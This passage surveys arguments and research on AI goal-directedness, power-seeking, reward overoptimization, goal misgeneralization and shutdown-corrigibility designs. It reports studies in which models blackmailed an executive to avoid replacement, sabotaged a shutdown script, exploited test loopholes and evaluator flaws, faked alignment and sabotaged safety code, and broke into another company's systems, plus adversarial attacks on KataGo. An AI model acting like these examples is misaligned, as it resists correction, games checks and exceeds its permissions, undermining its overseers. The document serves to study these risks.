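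Richard Ngo developed the objection in 2019 by asking what the agent's preferences are about. If they are about the state of the world at each moment, coherence rules out some behavior, but it also rules out sensible goals. For example, someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years, and the state of the world in any single year may not show whether this has happened. If the preferences are about whole histories, coherence rules out nothing. Uncertainty makes the problem worse, because observers can make almost any action look coherent by attributing strange enough beliefs to the agent.

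The argument regains some content if we count two histories as different outcomes only when the difference matters to developers or some other optimizing process. Nobody trains a robot to produce one exact sequence of twitches, so a utility function could no longer reward that sequence alone. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot on purpose. The argument then depends on what developers want and reward, which no theorem about preferences can establish.

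In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) replies that coherence can make some kinds of behavior more likely even if it rules none out. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. An observer could invent a utility function that favors exactly this sequence. But if the assistant actually prefers better memberships and more money, and weighs them inconsistently, it has reason to change its policy. So do its developers, and more consistent competitors may do better.

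Grace expects such changes to leave a system pursuing much the same things, but less wastefully. A system that trades a red ball for anywhere between 10 and 15 blue ones is more likely to settle on a rate of 12 than to develop a desire for one particular series of trades. She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that people have remained inconsistent in well-known ways despite a long history of selection.

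Her reply makes the argument depend again on what is inside the system, because an agent can correct its own inconsistency only if it has something like preferences that its behavior can fail to serve. Grace compares two parked cars. The couple in one are enjoying sitting together, while the couple in the other cannot agree where to go. The cars look the same now, but only the second couple have a conflict to resolve. The argument from outside pressure does not depend on this premise, because developers and competitors can reject a wasteful system whatever is inside it.

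Language models so far show uneven signs of this pressure. They choose consistently between clearly different options but much less consistently between close ones. But these results come from survey questions, where inconsistent answers carried no penalty. If Grace's argument is right, models should be more consistent on tasks where inconsistency wastes money or loses reward.

Other critics attack the first step. "There are no coherence theorems" (2023), an Alignment Forum post by Elliott Thornley and a co-author, argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies, which are strategies that leave it worse off by its own preferences than another it could have followed. The post mainly challenges the completeness axiom. Suppose an agent has no preference between a fast route and a cheap one, and that making the fast route slightly slower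 does not change this. The agent might swap the fast route for the cheap one, then swap the cheap one for the slower version of the fast one, and end up worse off than it started. It can avoid this loss and still keep its incomplete preferences by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

An agent with incomplete preferences can still miss out on gains when it faces many trades. Suppose a delivery firm refuses to weigh minutes against liters of fuel. On half of all days, it could save 10 minutes by using 1 extra liter, and on the other half it could save 10 liters by taking 1 extra minute. Accepting every trade would save an average of 4.5 minutes and 4.5 liters a day compared with refusing them all. The firm therefore has a reason to adopt a rule for these trades, but the rule need not rank every possible pair of options. Thornley's point matters for safety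 because some designs for AI systems that let people shut them down rely on incomplete preferences.

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examined the whole argument from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility and concluded that it fails. Together, these criticisms refute the claim that intelligence alone guarantees dangerous goals. They do not rule out Grace's weaker claim, which depends on how a system is trained and where inconsistency puts it at a disadvantage.

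### What the power-seeking theorems count

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alex Turner and colleagues tried to prove a form of instrumental convergence. They define a state's power roughly as the value an optimal agent could obtain from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose a robot can either shut down or enter a hallway that leads to three rooms. Once it shuts down or enters a room, it stays there, and later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. We give the shutdown state and the three rooms rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. In 18 of the 24 possible orders, the highest reward is in one of the rooms, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown.

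If we instead draw each reward at random between 0 and 1, the average reward is 0.5 for the shutdown state and 0.75 for the best of the three rooms. The hallway offers more power by Turner and colleagues' definition. Their theorems extend this counting argument to larger environments where one action leads to a copy of everything another action leads to, plus more. In those environments, most ways of assigning rewards to states favor the action that keeps more options open.

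The theorems do not require the agent to store its reward function, since a written list of actions can be an optimal policy. But they do require rewards to depend on states, such as which room the agent is in. If a reward function can depend on every detail of the agent's history, as the twitching robot's does, the majority that the theorems describe need not exist.

Counting reward functions also doesn't predict how a real agent will behave. A developer who wants the robot to shut down on request won't assign rewards at random, and can give the shutdown state a reward of 5. Real agents are rarely optimal, and Turner himself later argued that training need not produce an agent that pursues its reward.

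In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters can redirect it from one outcome to any of several others. For the robot, the parameters are the four rewards. Even a robot that always picked the *lowest* reward would end up in one of the rooms in 18 cases out of 24, because there are more rooms than shutdown states. The theorem does not apply to a robot built to shut down regardless of the rewards, because that robot is not retargetable.

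The procedure may be a planner or the training process that produces an agent. In the second case, the replaceable objective belongs to the developers, and the agent need not contain it, as with the costs behind ACAS X. For a trained network, the theorem helps us predict which behavior training will tend to select. To infer that the network is dangerous after training, we also have to assume that this behavior carries over to situations where the network could gain power over people.

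### Planning without a utility function

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, deliberately avoids relying on utility maximization. His argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. And they have strategic awareness, which means that these models show reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. His six premises, in shortened form, are:

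1. Building such systems will become possible and affordable by 2070.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Making versions that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than making versions that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
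6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in 2022. He states that planning in his sense requires neither an explicitly represented objective function nor expected-utility maximization. A system qualifies if it behaves enough like a planner that we can predict its behavior by asking which actions would promote its objectives. AlphaZero and MuZero count as planners, while thermostats and twitching robots do not. AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify as a planner just for doing so, since it may not have written the plan to advance an objective of its own.

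The third and fourth premises link planning to power-seeking. Carlsmith treats this link as an empirical claim with possible exceptions. He imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, plans to send electricity only to town A, although its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. Its objective is wrong, but it might never consider plans such as acquiring more computers or locking out its operators. Training might teach it to ignore such plans, since developers will punish any power-seeking they see. Carlsmith doubts that this would be easy to maintain, because the system would have to understand that more power would help it and consistently ignore this while planning.

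Some critics point out that most people don't devote their lives to gaining power. Carlsmith replies that power is usually hard for them to acquire, and that many ways of getting it would violate their ethics. Most people would not spend years trying to found a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Whether an AI system seeks power should likewise depend on its abilities, objectives and circumstances, as well as its capacity to plan.

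Carlsmith acknowledges that the concept of planning may mislead. A loose definition makes it easy to show that future systems will plan, but the prediction that they will seek power needs a stricter one, and the argument fails if it switches between the two. In a footnote, he therefore gives a version that avoids the language of agency. Suppose a system's behavior promotes a certain kind of result in many complex circumstances, and we should expect the same in a new circumstance where power would promote that result. Then we should expect the system to seek power there. He adds that this expectation is weaker if developers trained the system to achieve the result without visible power-seeking.

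### Sorting the arguments

The table sorts the arguments by what each requires of the system.

| Argument | What the system needs | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting its own utility function or inflating a register of wins | An objective or score that is stored within its reach | Stored utility |
| Protecting itself, its goal and its resources (Omohundro, Bostrom) | Pursuit of future outcomes, and a model that includes threats to them | Stable pursuit |
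| Coherence | An as-if utility over outcomes that people would recognize as different | Stable pursuit |
| Optimal policies seek power | A policy that is optimal for some reward on states | Stable pursuit |
| Planning with strategic awareness (Carlsmith) | Behavior that we can predict from its objectives, including in new situations | Stable pursuit |
| Retargetable training | Nothing in particular, but its training must respond to changes in reward | Neither |

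Some arguments about ordinary harm also don't require a system to store a utility function or stably pursue a goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Rose Hadshar, 2023) describes a healthcare system that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because less money was spent on Black patients, the system rated them as healthier than equally ill white patients. It did not have to pursue a goal to cause this harm. Carlsmith argues that such harm is easier to contain because the system will not work against people who try to correct it.

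If no advanced system stores a utility function, the arguments in the first group do not apply, but the other arguments do not depend on them. Suppose one chess robot calculates expected utilities and another runs a network that has learned to keep itself powered. The second robot guards the plug, finds another socket when someone cuts the cable, and does not protect the cable when cutting it would not stop the game. An operator who wants to turn it off faces the same problem as with the first robot, although there is no utility function to find. Conversely, a system with an explicit utility function is not dangerous in this way if its model leaves out everything beyond the board, as AlphaZero's does.

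Stable pursuit is still a substantial assumption, because it has to hold in situations where gaining power would help, and these may be very different from training. The second robot would be less worrying if it guarded only the socket it was trained with. Evidence against stable pursuit would therefore weaken most of the classic arguments, but the absence of a stored utility function would not.

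### Restatements for language-model agents

Recent versions of these arguments mostly belong to the second group. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from the fact that developers train modern AI systems and do not write goals into them. They argue that training a system to succeed at difficult tasks will make it behave as if it wants things, much as a chess program behaves as if it wants to win. Their argument does not require the system to have feelings or store a utility function, but it does require the wants to persist when the system faces new opportunities.

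Hadshar reported in 2023 that there were no public examples of misaligned power-seeking in AI systems. One of the researchers she interviewed suggested that systems were not yet goal-directed enough to show it. Experiments in 2025 produced behavior that resembles it. Anthropic gave language models control of a fictional company's email and let them discover that an executive who planned to replace them was having an affair. Many of the models tried to blackmail him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs of one version of the experiment. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems.

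The second result seems to fit Omohundro's argument, since a model that is off solves no more problems. But o3 may instead have learned a general habit of getting past obstacles, which would put the case in the third group. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could draw on Bostrom's point about copies and tell the model that another copy will finish the problems after the shutdown. A model that resists only to get the problems solved should then stop resisting, while a habit would probably persist. A model that kept resisting might instead be doing so because it values its own survival, so the test would work best alongside others that vary what resistance achieves.

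Højmark and colleagues (2026) came closer to this design with an experiment in which a late checkpoint of o3 adapted to what it had read about its grader. This adaptation is evidence of flexible pursuit in at least one kind of task, and a system that pursued a grader's approval in general would have reason to gain influence over the grader. By contrast, Zhou and Ackerman's null result (2026) suggests that the ranking a model gives when questioned is weak evidence that it will pursue what it ranks highest.

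Personas complicate the argument for goal preservation in particular. Gilg and colleagues found no clear evidence of preferences that persist across all of a network's characters, and without such preferences it is unclear which goal the network would protect from retraining. A single long task may provide enough stability for the other arguments, because the model keeps the same instructions throughout. A company that runs thousands of copies of a model under one prompt gives them all the same persona and task, which may supply much of the stability that the network lacks.

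## How do explicit and implicit objectives fail?

A system may reliably pursue the wrong result. If its developers wrote the objective down, the usual fault is that it only roughly captures what they want. A network that learns its objective may learn the wrong one even when the written reward is right. A system can also have the right objective but misjudge its situation or make errors that follow no pattern. These failures can look alike to a user, but they need different remedies.

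### Choosing by an imperfect measure

A Goodhart failure is a loss of true value caused by optimizing a measure that only approximates it. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart. Goodhart's law, as usually stated, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Random errors are enough to cause such a loss. Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance. If an option scores 4, its value and its error are equally likely to be responsible, so on average each contributes 2. The option with the highest score is therefore worth, on average, half its score. In general, when both means are zero,

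expected true value = score × Var(value) / [Var(value) + Var(error)]

If both variances are 1, the highest of 100 scores averages about 3.55, and the option with that score is worth about 1.77. The best option among the 100 is worth about 2.51, so the errors reduce the value of the choice by roughly 0.7. With 10,000 options, the highest score averages 5.45 and the chosen option is worth 2.72. A longer list widens the gap between score and value but still leads to a better choice.

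Someone who knows how large the errors are can allow for them. By the same formula, an option that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 is worth 1.5 on average, while one that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25 is worth 1.6. She should therefore choose the second option, even though its score is lower.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that true value can fall, on average, as the score rises only if the measure also has some other kind of error. In their example, a reward model is trained on answers where the longer ones are always better. It may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and a language model optimized against it will then write answers far too long to be useful.

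### Reward models pushed too far

To measure this effect, Gao and colleagues needed far more judgments than they could afford to collect from people, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the large one.

The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe the rise and fall in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-N and for reinforcement learning, the true score is approximately

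R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-N

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model. According to the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at d = α/β, so going twice as far as the best distance cancels the entire gain. According to the second, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the best distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

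Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimization. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early, because at any distance from the starting model, training with the penalty produced no better true score than training without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also calculate that developers can delay the decline by repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model as the language model changes.

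These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the true reward, and the formula for reinforcement learning fit these methods too. Correcting for answer length did not solve the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

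Over-optimization therefore doesn't require an explicit utility in the running system. It occurs when a program picks answers by their reward (best-of-N), when the reward model is used only in training, and when there is no separate reward model at all. Developers can correct it most easily in best-of-N, the only case that doesn't require retraining the language model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified model, each answer's reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and carries no information about any others. The best of N draws is, on average, at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, so the gain from M comparisons can grow no faster than about √log M. The gain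 is also limited to about √K, where K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Developers should therefore let K grow in step with log M, so each additional unit of divergence requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true score reachable with the smaller models closely followed √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest model. Over this range, M grows 500-fold but √log M grows by only 40%, so more data pushes back the point of over-optimization slowly. They selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a language model, so the result still needs testing in ordinary RLHF.

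### Search against a written evaluator

In mathematics, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks each solution. This program doesn't have to predict what people would prefer, but a search may still find flawed solutions that it accepts.

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for programs that score well on an evaluator supplied by the user. A language model repeatedly alters the best programs found so far, and the evaluator runs and scores each new version. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several. They also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem.

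The first problem they tried was to find a function that overlaps strongly with a shifted copy of itself for every shift between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411. The evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which approximates an area from a function's values at a limited number of points. In every attempt, AlphaEvolve eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimate and earned an impossibly high score.

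Suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a function between 0 and 1 by averaging its values at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else has an estimated area of 1 and a true area of 0. Few people would write such a function by accident, but a search that keeps whatever scores highest will tend to find one.

This explanation does not require the language model to have a goal of cheating, because selection by score is enough. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve in algebraic geometry, also warns that the system optimizes whatever its evaluator measures. Georgiev and colleagues encountered other gaps of this kind in evaluators. Some evaluators checked a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere, and others relied on a cheap and unreliable language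 model.

One remedy is to restrict what the search may propose. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they returned to the problem, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width, which leave no room for narrow spikes between the evaluator's points. Another remedy is to check the final solution separately. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), the search for a faster way to multiply large matrices used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds its results. The researchers then converted the final solution to exact fractions and recalculated everything, rounding any logarithms in the direction that could only weaken their claim. The search received no score from this check, so it could not adapt to it. That protection would weaken if researchers reran a search many times until some result passed.

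### The right reward and the wrong goal

In the cases above, the measure gave high scores to bad results. A trained agent can also fail in a way that its reward correctly marks as failure. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, agents would run past it to the end of the level.

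This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one that training rewarded. The agent still avoided enemies and crossed the level skillfully, so poor play does not explain the failure. The reward was also correct, since a run that misses the coin earns 0. But in the training levels, collecting the coin and reaching the right-hand end always happened together, so the reward could not favor one goal over the other.

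The experiment shows what the agent does, and the "goal" in it is an as-if utility. The agent may represent the end of the level as its target, or it may have learned to keep moving right and avoid whatever is in the way. Researchers could test this with levels that end on the left. Of the two, only an agent with a represented target should go left.

A planner with a correct reward table and a model that includes the coin's position would not have this problem, because it uses the reward to work out where to go. Developers of a trained agent, by contrast, have to vary the situations it learns from. Langosco and colleagues found that the more often they placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent ignored it. Complete variety may not be necessary, because when Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that had seen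 coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected them anywhere.

This remedy works only if developers realize in advance which features they need to separate. *CoinRun* (2023) tries a method that relies less on such foresight. After ordinary training, its agent continued to learn, without reward, in levels where the coin had moved, and reportedly learned to go for the coin. Developers would still need examples of the new situations before the agent's mistakes caused serious harm.

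### KataGo's blind spot

KataGo has an explicit utility that favors winning, and the rules of Go determine who has won. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs that defeat KataGo while playing so badly that amateurs beat them. Each program learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use its network to predict KataGo's replies.

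Their first adversary tricked KataGo, which was running without search, into ending the game by passing while KataGo was behind. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the protected version and got an adversary with a different strategy. It lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. This strategy also works against KataGo without the rule, as the table shows.

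| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but not enough. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is far stronger than any human with 4,096 simulations, and with 10 million it needs more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so either could be off by more than ten percentage points.

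For most of each lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then dropped sharply, often one move before the capture. This is evidence that KataGo's moves were still aimed at winning and that it had misjudged the position, whereas nothing suggests that the CoinRun agent misidentified the wall as a coin. A harsher penalty for losing would probably make little difference, because KataGo assigns almost no probability to a loss. As in AlphaEvolve's failure, the search relies on an estimate that is wrong in places, but here an opponent steers the game to those places.

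People can exploit the error too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program without help from a computer.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions partway through this kind of attack. By May 2023, the original adversary hardly ever beat the newest networks. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won again with a slightly different ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later networks and a more thorough defense, which alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary for nine rounds. In every row of the table, the adversary had trained against the version of KataGo it faced.

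| Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on attack positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |

These defenses make KataGo harder to beat, since the adversary needs more training and wins less often when KataGo searches deeply. But they protect much better against known attacks than against new variants. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended network. It won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move. They also built a Go program on a different type of network, a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat it too. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program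 meets only opponents that misjudge the same positions.

To people, the variations that defeat KataGo look minor and are all about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to recognize particular rings without learning the general idea. CoinRun agents improved quickly when the coin's position varied, but no one has yet found training positions varied enough to remove this weakness from KataGo.

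### From cheating on tests to wider misbehavior

Training on a flawed measure can also change how a model behaves on tasks the measure never covered. In an experiment published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks whose tests had known loopholes. The model learned to pass the tests without solving the tasks, which is an ordinary Goodhart failure. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in unrelated situations. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious requests and sometimes sabotaged code for safety research.

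The tests rewarded only the cheating, so the wider misbehavior is a failure of generalization. When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still exploited them, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. A plausible explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to act like a character who breaks rules, while cheating with permission does not. As in CoinRun, the reward was consistent with more than one way of generalizing, and other features of training determined which one the model learned.

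Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but some of the misbehavior remained when it acted as an agent. Testing a model only in conversation could therefore miss the problem.

During a test, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems. METR concluded in an August 2026 investigation that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

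### Errors that serve no goal

All the failures above are systematic, but a language model may also give a different wrong answer each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error is of this kind. They run the model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the correct answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has an average squared error of 9, all from bias, while one that answers 3 or −3 with equal probability has the same error, all from variance. If a model answers 1 or 5 with equal probability, its average answer is 3, so its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 4. Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of the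 error *error-incoherence*, which here is 4/13, or 31%. For multiple-choice questions, they use a similar formula based on KL divergence.

In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which could explain this increase, but longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, even though they were about equally accurate.

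As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, although this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that minimizes a simple mathematical function step by step. Larger transformers came closer to the minimum, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. They seemed to learn what to minimize sooner than they learned to minimize it reliably.

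Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, arguments for AI risk that assume stable pursuit are somewhat weaker for long tasks. But their measure, error-incoherence, cannot show that an individual failure had no goal. Suppose a model deliberately sabotages one run in ten, and we score sabotage as 1 and honest work as 0. The average score is 0.1, so the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. The model's error-incoherence is therefore 90%, even though every act of sabotage was deliberate.

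The tasks in the study also had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training rewarded roughly the right thing. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias to make up most of the error as models improve. Their findings are therefore compatible with those on over-optimization, and they argue for more work on badly specified rewards.

Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. If we average four independent answers from the model that says 1 or 5, the variance falls from 4 to 1 and the squared error from 13 to 10. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with one of the OpenAI models. Averaging is much harder when a model acts in the world, because it usually can't undo its first attempt and try again.

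### Symptoms, tests and remedies

Comparing the true result with the measured score, and with the system's own estimate if it has one, helps diagnose a failure. An over-optimized answer scores high despite a poor result, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin does poorly on both. KataGo also scores low when it loses, but its own estimate stays high until shortly before the end of the game.

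| Failure | Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimized reward model | The score rises while the quality of answers falls | Have people judge answers at several stages of optimization | Stop earlier, or retrain the reward model on new comparisons |
| Gap in a written evaluator | A score is impossibly high or a solution looks bizarre | Recalculate the result exactly or by another method | Restrict the solutions allowed, and keep a separate final check |
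| Goal misgeneralization | Skillful behavior earns little reward in new situations | Separate features that always occurred together in training | Vary those features during training |
| Wrong value estimate | The system is confident until just before it fails | Train an opponent to seek out its mistakes | Train on the positions found and search more, though both help only partly |
| Misbehavior learned from cheating | A model that exploits tests also misbehaves elsewhere | Test it on unrelated tasks, including ones where it acts as an agent | Close the loopholes, or permit the exploit explicitly during training |
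| Incoherent error | Repeated attempts fail in different ways | Run the same task many times and compare bias with variance | Combine several answers, and review actions that can't be undone |

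## Which safety methods need a utility that can be read or replaced?

Besides retraining a system, designers who can access its objective can make the system uncertain about that objective, add terms to it, or limit how strongly the system pursues it. Researchers developed most of these methods for agents that calculate expected utility. A language model normally has no separate utility function to adjust, so its developers rely on training and written instructions.

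### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off has a utility of 0.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If she knows which case holds and switches the robot off only in the bad one, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot therefore has no reason to disable its switch. Waiting is better because her decision depends on what the action is worth to her. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never be better than both acting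 at once and switching itself off.

But people make mistakes. If she decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, and the robot should still wait if e is below 46%. The table shows the same calculation for more confident robots.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
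| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its objective has an incentive to overrule anyone who might err. Overruling a person is sometimes right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for people of limited rationality, and advises against basing AI systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

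If the robot's belief about the action's value U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′ is the rate at which this probability rises with U. A correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. With μ = 1 and a human who never errs, Δ is 0.40 when σ is 2 but only 0.08 when σ is 1. A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, so designers can't just make σ as large as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

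*The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews the conditions for the result: the robot's uncertainty must be well calibrated, the human's decisions must be a good guide to what she wants, and she must be the robot's only source of that information. If the robot has another source, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. A robot that starts with wrong assumptions about her values or her rationality may also resist correction.

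### Compensating an agent for being shut down

Utility indifference leaves the agent certain of its objective and offsets the utility it would lose by shutting down. Stuart Armstrong proposed the idea in 2010, and Nate Soares and colleagues analyzed it in *Corrigibility* (2015). The designer writes one utility function for normal operation and another that rewards shutting down once someone presses a button, then adds a term to the second so that the agent expects the same total utility whether or not anyone presses it.

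Suppose a robot expects a utility of 10 from finishing its work and 0 from shutting down. There is a 30% chance that someone will press its shutdown button, and disabling the button would reduce the robot's utility by 1. Leaving the button alone is then worth 7, and disabling it is worth 9. Adding 10 to the utility of shutting down raises the value of leaving the button alone to 10, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But the added amount has to be exact. If it were 12, the robot would do best to press the button itself. If it were 8, the robot would disable the button if doing so reduced its utility by less than 0.6.

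The effect of the compensation also depends on which expected utility it matches. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version that gives the robot the utility it would expect once it is in a situation where someone can press the button. That robot may still gain by avoiding such situations, or by turning itself into a robot without a button.

Even with exact compensation, the robot plans as if nobody will press the button, because it loses nothing if someone does. It therefore has no reason to repair a broken button, and according to *Human Control* (2023), it may build other agents that ignore shutdown instructions. *Human Control* proves that the method works under certain conditions, including that people stay vigilant and can still shut down everything the agent has built. Soares and colleagues wanted the utility function itself to prevent such subagents, but *Corrigibility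 with Utility Preservation* (2019) notes that they proved their own designs did not meet all their requirements.

Perfect indifference may be the wrong aim. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, would replace indifference with a prohibition. His agent first compares options by how seriously it expects them to violate its duties, rounding very small expected violations to zero. It uses expected value only to break ties. The agent may prefer that nobody press the button, but no amount of value justifies interfering. Barrington concedes that such an agent would look for loopholes, so designers would have to word the duties precisely.

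### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how hard a system optimizes. The designer supplies a utility function, a fraction q and a base distribution of actions she considers fairly safe, such as the actions people usually take. The program ranks these actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top q of the distribution. No action is then more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. If one action in 100,000 is disastrous and q is 1%, the chance of disaster is at most one in 1,000, even if the utility function ranks the disastrous action first.

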